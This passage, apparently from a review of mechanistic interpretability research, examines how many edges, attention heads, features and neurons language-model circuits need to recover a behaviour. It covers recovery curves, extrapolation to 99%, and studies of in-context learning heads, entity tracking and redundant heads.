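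On the later-year task, both models' recovery curves bend much more sharply. Both models recover 88% with 128 edges, or about 1.5 edges a point, and pass 90% at 256. The standard model then needs 8,000 edges to reach 95%, so each of the next few points takes over a thousand edges. The robust model needs 2,000, but Elimadi does not consider this a fair comparison because the robust model is worse at the task. It puts 44 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 67 for the standard model. The two tasks can be compared within the standard model, where the later-year task takes about an eighth as many edges as IOI to reach 85% but half as many to reach 95%. A task that needs few edges to reach 85% can therefore still need many more to reach 95%.

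### Diminishing returns in learned features

Elimadi also counted learned features, using a sparse autoencoder trained to express each residual stream vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries. The dictionary had 12,288 entries, with an average of 32 in use per token, and covered the stream at a single point about two-thirds of the way through the model. Elimadi used gradients to estimate how much each feature active at the relevant words affected the task score, then counted how many of the largest effects were needed to reach 50%, 80% and 90% of the total.

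| Task and model | Active features | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, standard | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| IOI, robust | 1,196 | 43 | 163 | 276 |
| Later year, standard | 563 | 14 | 54 | 90 |
| Later year, robust | 360 | 8 | 33 | 63 |

For IOI in the standard model, the first 50 percentage points take about one feature each, the next 30 about five each and the next 10 about 15 each. The last 10 take the remaining 1,269 features, or about 127 each. The pattern resembles the edge curve with a gentler bend, but here the percentages are shares of estimated effects, added up without regard to sign. Elimadi did not run the model with only the top 343 features, so the table doesn't show how much of the behaviour those features would recover.

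Simpler representations went with smaller circuits only in the tail, not at moderate levels of recovery. The robust model has 26% fewer active features on IOI, and its autoencoder reconstructs the stream slightly more accurately, but both models need 1,000 edges to reach 85% recovery.

### What the curve predicts for 99%

It is tempting to extend such a curve and read off the cost of 99%. The answer depends on how F approaches 100%, and three simple shapes are natural candidates:

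- **Exponential:** 1 − F = A·e^(−k/c). Each fixed number of extra edges removes the same fraction of what is missing. This would happen if the contributions of successive edges shrank by a constant factor.
- **Power law:** 1 − F = A·k^(−b). Each doubling of the circuit removes the same fraction of what is missing.
- **Logarithmic:** F = a + b·ln k. Each doubling adds the same number of points, as it would if the edge at rank r contributed in proportion to 1/r. This shape has to break down eventually, or F would pass 100%.

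Suppose the standard model's IOI curve crosses 90% at exactly 4,000 edges and 95% at exactly 16,000. If the approach is exponential, every additional 12,000 edges halve the missing share, and 99% takes about 44,000 edges. A logarithmic curve gains five points each time the edge count quadruples and reaches 99% at about 48,500. Under a power law, each quadrupling halves the missing share, so 99% takes 400,000. All three estimates are impossible because the whole graph has 32,491 edges and recovers 100% by definition.

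The raw values allow a better test. Fitting each shape to the values at 1,000 and 8,000 edges (87% and 91%) gives predictions for the larger sizes, which can be compared with the measurements:

| Shape | F at 16,000 edges | F at 32,491 edges | Edges needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 94% | 98% | 50,000 |
| Logarithmic | 92% | 94% | 512,000 |
| Power law | 92% | 93% | 2 billion |
| Measured | 98% | 100% | between 16,000 and 32,491 |

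All three miss the late rise. Even with the most favourable rounding of the two fitted values, the exponential reaches only 95% at 16,000 edges. Any curve that rises slowly through most of the graph must steepen at some point, because the endpoint is fixed at 100%.

The reason for the rise between 8,000 and 16,000 edges is unclear. Thousands of weak edges may each add a little. Alternatively, EAP-IG may have ranked a few important edges too low, as EAP did with the edge into the first MLP layer in the subject–verb task, or some edges may help only when certain other edges are present. Testing more sizes in that range would narrow this down, since a sudden jump would suggest a few misranked edges and a steady climb would suggest many weak ones. The seven points can't yet be counted as evidence for a long tail of small contributions.

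At 2,000 and 4,000 edges, the logarithmic curve and the power law differ by less than half a percentage point, and both are within a point of the measurements. Yet the numbers of edges they predict for 99% differ by a factor of about 4,000. Each curve has two adjustable numbers and can be fitted exactly to any two points, so only the remaining one or two points test it, and those are known only to the nearest percent. Telling the curves apart would take measurements over a much wider range, but the range from 1,000 edges to the whole graph spans only a factor of 32.

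None of these shapes describes the other three curves exactly, because each of those curves falls somewhere. Between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, the robust model loses five points on IOI and the standard model loses seven on the later-year task. These losses are as large as the gains being measured. Near the top of the curve, adding another thousand edges may lower the recovered share, so the number of edges needed for each further percent is more meaningful as an average over a wide range than at any single point.

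### A few necessary edges inside a large circuit

Most work on other tasks and larger models reports circuit size at a single threshold, which gives one point on the curve. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports the size at which circuits in four models cross 85%. The prompts come in pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The verb calls for a person in the first prompt and a thing or an event in the second. The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus that of more than 400 nouns for inanimate things. The study measures size in connections between components and counts a head's query, key and value inputs from the same source as one connection.

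| Model | Connections at the first size to reach 85% | F at that size | F after ablating the top 20 | F after ablating the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 86% | 1.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92% | 3.1% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 88% | 5.6% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 86% | 1.5% | 58% |

In GPT-2 small, the 1,342 connections correspond to 3,188 edges in the usual count, about three times the 1,000 that Elimadi's standard model needed for 85% on IOI. The researchers suggest that animacy takes more edges because it draws on word meanings, the plausibility of events and expectations about who or what causes them.

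The last two columns show that recovering most of the behaviour takes thousands of connections, but ablating the 20 highest-ranked ones in the intact model almost destroys it. The researchers also ablated other sets of 20, drawn from the connections ranked 21st to 200th, and none had nearly as large an effect.

The asymmetry makes sense if the top 20 connections form a bottleneck. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, and the connection from the token input to the first MLP layer has one of the highest scores in these circuits. If that connection carries the value from the other prompt, much of the information that later components receive is about the wrong verb, however many of those components are intact. A few early connections can therefore be necessary even if they do little by themselves. The researchers also removed the top 20 and searched the rest of the graph for a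 backup circuit, but the best one recovered less than 6%. They take this as evidence against a backup, but the evidence is weak if later components get their information about the verb mainly through the removed connections, because a backup would need the same information.

Counting the connections necessary for a behaviour gives a very different picture from counting those sufficient for it. A plot of F against the number of top connections ablated would drop almost to zero at 20 and show no tail. The tail appears only when the kept connections must produce the behaviour alone.

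In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found another fairly large circuit in protein language models, which learn to fill in masked amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, so a model can fill a gap in one copy by looking at the other. In ESM-3, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, reaching 85% took about 14% of the components when the copies were identical and about 17% when they differed by some mutations. The circuit for imperfect copies also worked on identical ones, but the circuit for identical copies did not work on imperfect ones, so the extra components apparently do something that the harder task requires.

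These are shares of heads and MLP layers, not of edges, and the choice of unit also matters within the study. The circuit for imperfect copies contains most of the MLP layers, but keeping only about 3% of the neurons in each lowered the recovered share only from 85% to about 80%. Most of the other neurons in those layers therefore contribute to the last few points or to nothing.

### Shares and counts in larger models

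Circuits in bigger models tend to have more components but make up a smaller share of the network. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits that recover at least 80% of each of four simple behaviours in the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training data. Between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the number of components in the circuit rose with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The trend is only suggestive, because it rests on five models and the averages include early stages of training, when the models could not yet do the tasks.

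In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies the same family, the share of edges that circuits took up fell as the models grew, from 30.9% in the 70-million-parameter model to 2.8% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The exception was the 1-billion-parameter model, whose 9.1% was more than double the 4.4% of the 410-million-parameter model. This is probably because the 1-billion model has fewer but wider parts, with 128 attention heads to the smaller model's 384. The share seems to follow the number of available edges more closely than the number of parameters.

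For someone who wants to understand a circuit piece by piece, the number of connections matters, and the circuit's share of the model's connections can be misleading. In the animacy results, the study describes Qwen's circuit as much the smallest because it contains 1.74% of the model's connections, compared with between 7% and 13% for the other three models. Yet Qwen's circuit has 12,017 connections, more than twice as many as Gemma's and nine times as many as GPT-2's, because Qwen has far more connections overall.

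### Harder questions and mixed tasks

The largest edge counts come from questions without a common template. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for a separate circuit for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with 386,713 edges. F is unreliable for single questions because the clean and corrupted scores can be almost equal. On one marketing question, the clean score was −0.04 and the corrupted score was −0.16, so a circuit that scored 0.10 had an F above 200%. Wu and Barez therefore use a variant that penalises overshooting as much as falling short and never goes below zero.

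On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the graph, to do better than randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found from a paraphrase of a question sometimes worked where the circuit for the original wording failed, so they developed a search that samples many candidate circuits and keeps the best. Across MMLU, the resulting circuits recovered roughly 60% on average with 1.3% of the edges, about 5,000. They conclude that EAP-IG needed so many edges because it ranked them poorly, not because real questions lack compact circuits. Gradients for a single prompt are noisy and don't capture how edges combine.

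The improvement is large, but an accidental match is especially likely when a search picks the best of many circuits based on one number for one question. Also, 60% covers only the steep part of the curve, so we can infer little from this result about how many edges the last 10% requires.

Mixing several mechanisms in one set of prompts can also inflate a circuit, as the two subject–verb templates suggested. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits containing 5% of the edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The circuit for addition recovered 92%, and the circuit for entity binding, which involves remembering which object is in which box, recovered 60%. Neither circuit worked on the other's task. A single circuit of the same size, found using an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt, recovered 92% on addition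 and 70% on entity binding.

A single named task can contain a similar mixture. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

The mixed circuit also shows that 5% of edges can be more than a task needs. It is the same size as the addition circuit but contains only 43% of that circuit's edges, yet it recovers no less on addition. Some of the entity-binding edges may have made up for the missing ones, although the entity-binding circuit alone recovered just 12% on addition. The simpler explanation is that many of the edges ranked in the top 5% for addition add nothing to the recovered share.

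## The many weak attention heads behind the remainder

A recovery curve shows how many edges are in the tail but not what they do. Attention heads are easier to study individually than edges, because a model has hundreds or thousands of heads but up to millions of edges. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe in detail a behaviour that many weak heads produce together. They studied how three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt.

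### A lookup carried out by groups of heads

Each prompt lists short sentences with made-up labels. For example, "bar" might follow every complaint and "foo" every compliment. The last sentence has no label, and the model must supply one. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model can't have learned the rule in training and has to get it from the prompt.

In Qwen3-4B, the model that Gao and Gao examined most closely, four groups of heads carry out most of the task. At each label, about twenty writers in the middle layers record the class of the preceding sentence. The vector at "foo" then holds both the label's identity and the fact that it followed a compliment. At the end of the prompt, about ninety readers in the upper layers attend to the labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy the identity of those labels. Copiers in the last six layers convert the information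 the readers have collected into logits. The fourth group, 24 brakes, lowers the logit of whichever label came last, much as the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name in indirect object identification. This offsets the readers' stronger attention to recent examples, which would otherwise bias the model towards the latest label.

The score, called the margin, is essentially the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). At 0.68 nats the right label is about twice as probable as the wrong one, and at 2 nats it is about seven times as probable.

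### How the answer divides among the heads

The model's final vector is the sum of what its components add, so the margin splits exactly into contributions from each head and MLP layer. With twelve examples in the prompt, the average margin in Qwen is 0.68 nats. Replacing the last sentence with one of the other class shifts the margin by 1.33 nats, so that the model favours the other label by about as much.

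No head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. The 1.33-nat swing needs at least four, since a head can go from adding 0.2 to subtracting 0.2. In practice, the swing is spread across far more heads than this minimum. Fourteen of the model's 1,152 heads account for half of it, and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, the second model, the counts are 8 and 45.

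These counts show the same diminishing returns as the edge curves. In Qwen, the first 50 percentage points take about 0.3 heads each and the next 30 about one each. But these percentages are shares of direct contributions, which are credited only to the last component to handle the information. Measured this way, the heads in the last six layers contribute 1.12 of the 1.33 nats and the readers' layers only 0.36, while the late MLP layers subtract 0.25. Another experiment shows a much larger effect from the readers. Gao and Gao changed the class of one example sentence, then copied the outputs of just twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original run. This produced about 60% of the change in the margin. Only about a third of the readers' effect goes straight to the logits, and the rest passes through later heads and MLP layers.

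Direct contributions were also a poor guide to the effect of removing heads. Gao and Gao used the contributions of the seven largest copiers to predict that ablating them would reduce performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.56 to an improvement of 0.24.

### Weak one at a time, strong together

To find out which heads matter, they ablated each upper-layer head alone, ranked the heads by their effect on the margin, then ablated the top-ranked heads together on new prompts. The table gives the changes in nats.

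| Group | Heads | Largest effect of one head | Effect of the whole group | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, Qwen3-4B | 20 | −0.09 | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Brakes, Qwen3-4B | 24 | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Readers, Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Brakes, Llama-3.2-3B | 24 | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The Llama results are the most striking because almost no single head has a large effect. Of the 288 heads in the layers tested, 271 each changed the margin by at most 0.03 nats. Keeping only the heads above that level would have left 17, fewer than the 24 ranked as brakes. Yet ablating those 24 together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. The test used new prompts, so the ranking must have reflected real differences between heads, even among effects this small.

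The brakes' single effects could barely add up to their joint effect of 1.90. At least seven of the 24 lie within the 0.03 limit, so the other 17 would have to average about 0.10 when no single effect exceeds 0.12, and at least one of the larger effects belongs to a reader. Self-repair is a more likely explanation. If the remaining brakes partly compensate for a missing one, single ablations understate each brake's effect. However, the 95% interval for the joint effect runs from 1.12 to 2.67, so simple addition remains possible. Both groups were also harder to detect when the model had six examples instead of twelve, which made the task harder. The brakes' joint effect fell to 0.57 nats, and the readers' effect could not be distinguished from noise.

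The writer heads are also weak individually. None carries more than 5% of the effect of changing an example's class, while the top twenty together carry 64% to 92%. Ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

### Keeping only the named heads

These tests show that the groups are necessary, or at least influential. To test sufficiency, Gao and Gao kept 67 heads, including the twenty top-ranked readers, and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. They did this only at the last position, so the writers' outputs at the labels were unaffected. Ablating heads at every position would be a harder test and might require keeping more heads.

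The test could not separate good circuits from bad ones when each missing head was given its average output over ordinary text. The 67 heads then preserved none of the behaviour. On prompts with the labels "foo" and "bar", the margin fell from 0.55 to −0.88 nats, compared with −0.79 for a random set of the same size and −0.81 with no heads kept. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' actual outputs than averages over the task's own prompts. Replacing about a thousand heads with them made the final vector unlike any the late layers had received before, and no selection of heads could have corrected it. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing.

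Values from matched prompts solved that problem, but the first version of the new test contained a subtler mistake. Each set of sentences appeared in the data with more than one pair of made-up labels, and the replacement values came from the same sentences with the other pair, so the replaced heads could still carry information about the right class. Because of this leak, an enlarged set of 79 heads appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats, but it fell short by 0.28 nats when the prompts were properly matched.

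*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes a related difficulty. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean ablation barely distinguished between sets of heads, so the researchers used zero ablation instead. They treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

The 79 heads are the original 67 plus twelve that Gao and Gao found by ablating each head in the first 28 layers one at a time. The table below gives the margins when the replacement values come from properly matched prompts. The recovered share F uses the run with no heads as its floor.

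| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | F | Margin, "zorp" and "quil" | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 100% | 1.14 | 100% |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 229% | 2.40 | 233% |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 59% | 0.67 | 51% |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 6% | 0.16 | −3% |
| None | −0.14 | 0% | 0.19 | 0% |

Gao and Gao's summary is that 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. That is a fair middle value, but without subtracting the floor the share ranges from 49% to 77%, depending on the labels and on whether the replacement is a single matched prompt or an average. Even at the ends of that range, these heads clearly do something that random heads do not, and a good deal of the margin is still missing.

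### What the missing share consists of

Part of the remainder comes from more heads doing jobs that Gao and Gao had already described, and the longer list of heads added no new step. Eight of the twelve added heads came from layers 20 to 27, and all eight do these known jobs. Four are readers that the top-twenty cut had left out, two help to work out the class of the new sentence, and two read information about the prompt as a whole.

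The largest loss comes from the first twenty layers, where it is much harder to identify what is missing. Ablating all the unnamed heads there at the last position lowers the margin by 0.16 nats for one kind of label and 0.29 for the other. Yet when Gao and Gao ablated those layers' 640 heads one at a time, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Ablating the four strongest early heads together lowered it by only 0.06 nats. Gao and Gao describe the rest as a sum of some six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each. If these effects simply added, they would have to mostly cancel, because six hundred effects of 0.003 nats in the same direction would total 1.8 nats. This is a clear long tail, but Gao and Gao treat these layers as the part of the model that reads the new sentence, and so as the circuit's input. On that view, explaining how the model looks up a label takes less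 than explaining everything that affects the label.

Interactions between heads also make up part of the remainder. For the heads in layers 22 and 23 outside the original 67, the effects of ablating each head alone on prompts with "zorp" and "quil" add up to a loss of only 0.01 nats, because some heads help and others hinder. Ablating them all at once gives a loss of 0.36 nats. Removing some of these heads helps when the rest of the model is intact but not when the others are gone, so single-head effects could not have predicted the loss from leaving out the whole group.

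The last eight layers behave in the opposite way. Ablating their unnamed heads raises the margin by 0.09 nats for one kind of label and 0.17 for the other. Some of these heads raise the margin and others lower it, and those that lower it have the larger combined effect. Removing them all makes the model prefer the right label more strongly, but it also takes the circuit further from the model it is supposed to describe.

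That explains the odd result for 189 heads. The extra 110 came from prompts whose labels were real words, such as "animal" and "food". With these heads included, the circuit contains 16% of the model's heads and gives more than twice the intact margin. It is farther from F = 100% than a circuit with no heads, so it matches the intact model less well by the distance that the benchmark measure CMD uses. Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the lookup happens, because ablating the leftover heads in those layers no longer hurts performance. That result is good evidence that they found the heads that help, but it isn't evidence that the leftover heads do nothing.

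On prompts with real words as labels, the larger circuit comes much closer to the model. Gao and Gao also ran each prompt with its labels swapped, to separate the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the words' ordinary meanings. The 189-head circuit loses only 0.16 of the 2.87 nats in the first part, while the original named heads kept about a quarter of it. Many of the added heads attend to made-up labels in the same way, but barely affect the answer on those prompts. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many more heads can copy a familiar word such as "animal" to the output than can copy an arbitrary token. The number of heads that matter therefore depends on the labels as well as on the rule for choosing between them.

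### Boosting a few readers

If the model uses many readers only because each is too weak, a few stronger ones should be able to replace them. Gao and Gao tested this by multiplying the outputs of three readers in Qwen. With the rest of the model intact, doubling the outputs raised the margin by 0.40 nats for "zorp" and "quil" and by 0.25 for "foo" and "bar". Doubling the outputs of three random heads raised it by 0.04 and 0.03. Multiplying the readers' outputs by four still helped, but multiplying them by eight lowered the margin by more than half a nat.

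Next they ablated the other seventeen of the twenty top-ranked readers and boosted the remaining three:

| Change to the model | "zorp" and "quil" | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen readers ablated | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Seventeen ablated, three others multiplied by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

The boost made up for about half of the loss with one kind of label and an eighth with the other. Multiplying by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. They say it is still an open question why training spread the computation this way.

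The experiment counts against the idea that the seventeen heads are just copies of the three. This evidence is weakened because the rest of the network doesn't normally receive multiplied outputs. Multiplying a head's output by four also multiplies anything irrelevant in it, and the failure at a factor of eight shows that a large boost can do harm even when nothing is missing. Three readers might also be too few where six or seven would be enough. A better test could boost only the part of each output that distinguishes the two labels, and vary the number of readers.

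### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) also found a circuit with dozens of heads, in an older model, Llama-7B, and on a different task. They gave the model descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what one of them contained. The heads form four groups that pass information along a chain. The first three groups locate the right object in the prompt, and the last group retrieves it from that position.

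Their method ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so they took the top 50, 25, 10 and 5 for the four groups, or 90 in all. To remove the redundant ones, they tested each head while some of its strongest neighbours were also missing, and dropped it if including it improved the circuit's accuracy by less than 1%. This test, which Gao and Gao did not run, can reveal heads that look useless in the intact model but contribute when others are missing. It removed only 18 heads, a fifth of the total. Of the 72 left, 40 belong to the group that fetches the object.

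Each of the 72 is a head at a particular position in the text. A few heads appear at more than one position, so the list contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024. The circuit answers 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model, when all other heads are set to their means and all the MLP layers are left on. Random circuits of the same size score 0%, below the 14% that guessing among the seven objects would give.

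A circuit can match the full model's accuracy and still leave out relevant components. When Prakash and colleagues removed the group of object-fetching heads from the circuit, its accuracy fell to zero, but when they removed the same heads from the full model, its accuracy was still 19%. Heads outside the circuit can evidently do some of the fetching, although the circuit reaches full accuracy without them.

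Two results from the same study can serve as points on a recovery curve. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B with extra training on arithmetic, tracks the boxes better, with 82% accuracy. The 72-head circuit recovers 89% of that accuracy in Goat-7B, and a 175-head circuit found by searching in Goat-7B recovers 99%. The first 89 percentage points therefore take about 0.8 heads each, and the next ten take about ten heads each. The comparison is rough because the larger circuit includes only 54 of the 72 heads and the two circuits came from searches in different models.

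On its own, the 175-head circuit reaches 77% accuracy in the original Llama-7B, eleven percentage points above the intact model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads left out work against the right answer, although nobody has shown what those heads do.

### Heads that can stand in for one another

Several weak heads may each add a necessary part of the answer, or they may all do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found duplication in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The model is given two pictures with random labels, then a third from the same class as one of them, and has to output the matching label. Its second layer does this with induction heads, which find an earlier match to the current item and copy what came after it.

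The trained model is right 99.99% of the time. It is right 98% of the time with only its strongest second-layer head left on, and about 98% of the time with only that head switched off. Ablating any other single head has almost no effect. Even the strongest head therefore looks nearly irrelevant when measured by necessity, although it is almost sufficient alone. Several of the weaker heads also do well alone.

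Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, meaning that their contributions to the answer sum. The accuracies show that no particular head is indispensable, but they are too close to 100% to show that the contributions sum, because once the answer is right, further support for it doesn't change the accuracy. Singh and colleagues also retrained the model from the same starting point with only one second-layer head active throughout. They did this for each of the eight heads, and the model learned the training task almost perfectly every time, though more slowly than with all eight.

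Larger models also show signs of duplication. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, attached a gate between 0 and 1 to the output of every head in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the gates to help the model predict the right text for a task, with a slight pressure to close, so a gate that stayed open indicated a head that helped. In a typical run, about a quarter of the heads helped with grammar or commonsense questions, and about half with mathematics.

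Repeating the procedure with ten random seeds produced different sets of heads. On grammar, around 70% of the heads helped in at least one run, but at most 1.5% helped in all ten. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% helped in all ten, which suggests that heads are less interchangeable on harder problems. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping circuits, each sufficient on its own. Combining the heads from several runs would therefore give a much longer list than any one circuit needs, and part of a tail may consist of heads from these alternative circuits.

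Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, found a mixture of dominant and weak heads in the model they call Gemma-9B. They ran a random search for important heads twenty times on each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sum is correct and whether a short word problem has the right answer. A few "super-heads" appeared in almost every search for grammar and sums, but none did for word problems. The super-heads hardly overlapped between tasks, but grammar and sums shared about 20% of their heads when less frequently selected heads were included.

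The shared heads may be general-purpose parts that help a little with many tasks, but the study is only limited evidence for this. It classes heads as "weak" by how often a search selected them, not by the size of their effect. The searches also required only a small recovery in accuracy. On sums, a simple classifier reading the model's final vector was 99% accurate with all heads on and 55% accurate with the most important layers off, and any ten heads from the selected set had to raise accuracy only to about 66%. The classifier shows what information the final vector contains, which may differ from what the model uses to answer. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that the selected heads varied between searches, and suggest that several equivalent circuits may exist.

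### Where a few heads dominate

Some steps in the lookup that Gao and Gao describe do depend on very few heads. In Qwen, two heads carry 40% of the effect of changing the class of the last sentence, while random pairs carry almost none. Qwen's heads share their keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in the main reading layers carry about half of the effect of exchanging the labels. Sixteen early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, which is the cue for the reading heads to start copying. Gao and Gao suggest that a step concentrates in a few heads when it needs little output strength. The task doesn't determine how concentrated a step is, however, because SmolLM3 and Llama spread the work of Qwen's two heads over many.

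Looking up a label by class doesn't in itself require dozens of heads. Gao and Gao trained a small transformer, with four layers of eight heads each, on a synthetic version of the task. It reached margins near 10 nats using one or two heads in the last layer to look up the label.

Copying a repeated sequence is another case where a small set of heads is necessary. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies 11 of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model as induction heads. Ablating all 11 reduced the model's accuracy on a copying test to zero, and ablating one particular head halved it. However, the intact model was right only 3.7% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. The result also depended on finding the whole group, since an earlier ablation of six heads, chosen by a different method, removed only 43% of the accuracy.

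In other models, removing a handful of leading heads has surprisingly little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that the five strongest induction heads matter on their own in four of the models tested, but that in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large other heads compensate for most of their loss. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports that, on a classification task, ablating the six heads that seemed most responsible for positive answers lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by only 0.014, to 0.898.

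Model size seems to be part of the reason. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models handle words with several meanings, ablating chosen heads clearly hurt a 14-million-parameter model but had only a small effect on a 410-million-parameter one. Gao and Gao compared sizes more directly by ablating each upper-layer head individually in four Qwen3 models.

| Model size | Heads tested | Readers found | Largest reader's effect, as a share of the intact margin |
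|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 288 | 70 | 22% |
| 1.7 billion | 288 | 48 | 18% |
| 4 billion | 640 | 89 | 18% |
| 8 billion | 640 | 103 | 15% |

They take this as a sign that larger models spread the reading over more heads. The counts alone are weak evidence for this, because the two larger models had more than twice as many heads to test, and a smaller share of their heads are readers than in the smallest model. The last column is better evidence, since it shows that even the strongest reader accounts for less of the answer as the models grow.

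## Counting neurons and learned features, with and without cancellation

A single attention head or MLP layer can do several jobs at once, so many researchers divide the network into smaller units. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, or 36,864 in total, and a circuit that includes a whole layer may use only a few of that layer's neurons. Circuits described in smaller units tend to contain more units but a smaller share of the network.

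They also expose contributions that cancel. Suppose one part of a head's output adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer and another part subtracts 2.9. The head as a whole contributes 0.1 and may not make the list, but counting its parts separately gives two large contributions of opposite sign. If contributions are summed by absolute value, the total to explain for this head rises from 0.1 to 5.9, although the network is the same.

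### Learned features and reconstruction errors

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Elimadi used to count features, rewrites a vector x inside the model as

x = Σ f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is the direction of one learned feature, and f_i(x) is how much of that feature is present, which is zero for most features on any given token. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features do not reproduce.

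The error complicates the counting because it has as many dimensions as x, which is 512 in Pythia-70M. It can carry information about the answer, but it has no label. A circuit without errors consists only of features, but it describes a degraded copy of the model. Including the errors preserves the model exactly but adds a few unexplained parts, each of which may have the effect of many features.

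In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) treated each error as a component that could be included in the circuit. They studied how two models choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored every feature and error at every position with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold and mean-ablated the rest. Lowering the threshold gave larger circuits, and measuring recovery at each size gave a curve.

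About 100 features and errors recovered most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits built from neurons needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half of the behaviour.

The errors account for part of this advantage. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that one error term is not comparable with one neuron, so they also tested circuits without errors. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the models and lowered the highest share that any circuit could recover. Leaving out only the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The counts also cover only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early components mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit.

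As with animacy, far fewer parts were necessary than sufficient. Ablating only a few features in the otherwise intact model eliminated its ability to choose the verb, even with all the errors left in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

To understand what the features do, Marks and colleagues had to use much smaller circuits. For sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb, such as "The girl that the teacher sees", they labelled 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each of these circuits recovered only 21% of the behaviour, but the researchers could still identify a simple procedure. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry that information past it, and others promote the matching verb forms. The remaining 79% may come from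 more features doing the same jobs or from something else, and we can't tell which from the labelled circuits.

### Neurons inside the MLP layer

The 50,000 neurons that Marks and colleagues counted in Gemma were coordinates of the residual stream and of the vectors that components write to it, which is a different sense of "neuron" from the one used for GPT-2 above. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, then combines the results into an output vector. If one hidden neuron writes a small amount to each of 1,000 output coordinates, preserving its effect requires keeping one neuron inside the layer or about 1,000 coordinates outside it.

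Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the subject–verb experiments with hidden neurons. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they needed about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than output coordinates for the same recovery. They found a similar ratio in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the earlier study, so the change of model does not explain the difference. They hypothesize that applying the nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately makes a network more likely to align its features with individual hidden neurons. The attribution scores are consistent with this. They were more spread out for hidden neurons, with more extreme values, so fewer top-ranked units are needed to reach the same total.

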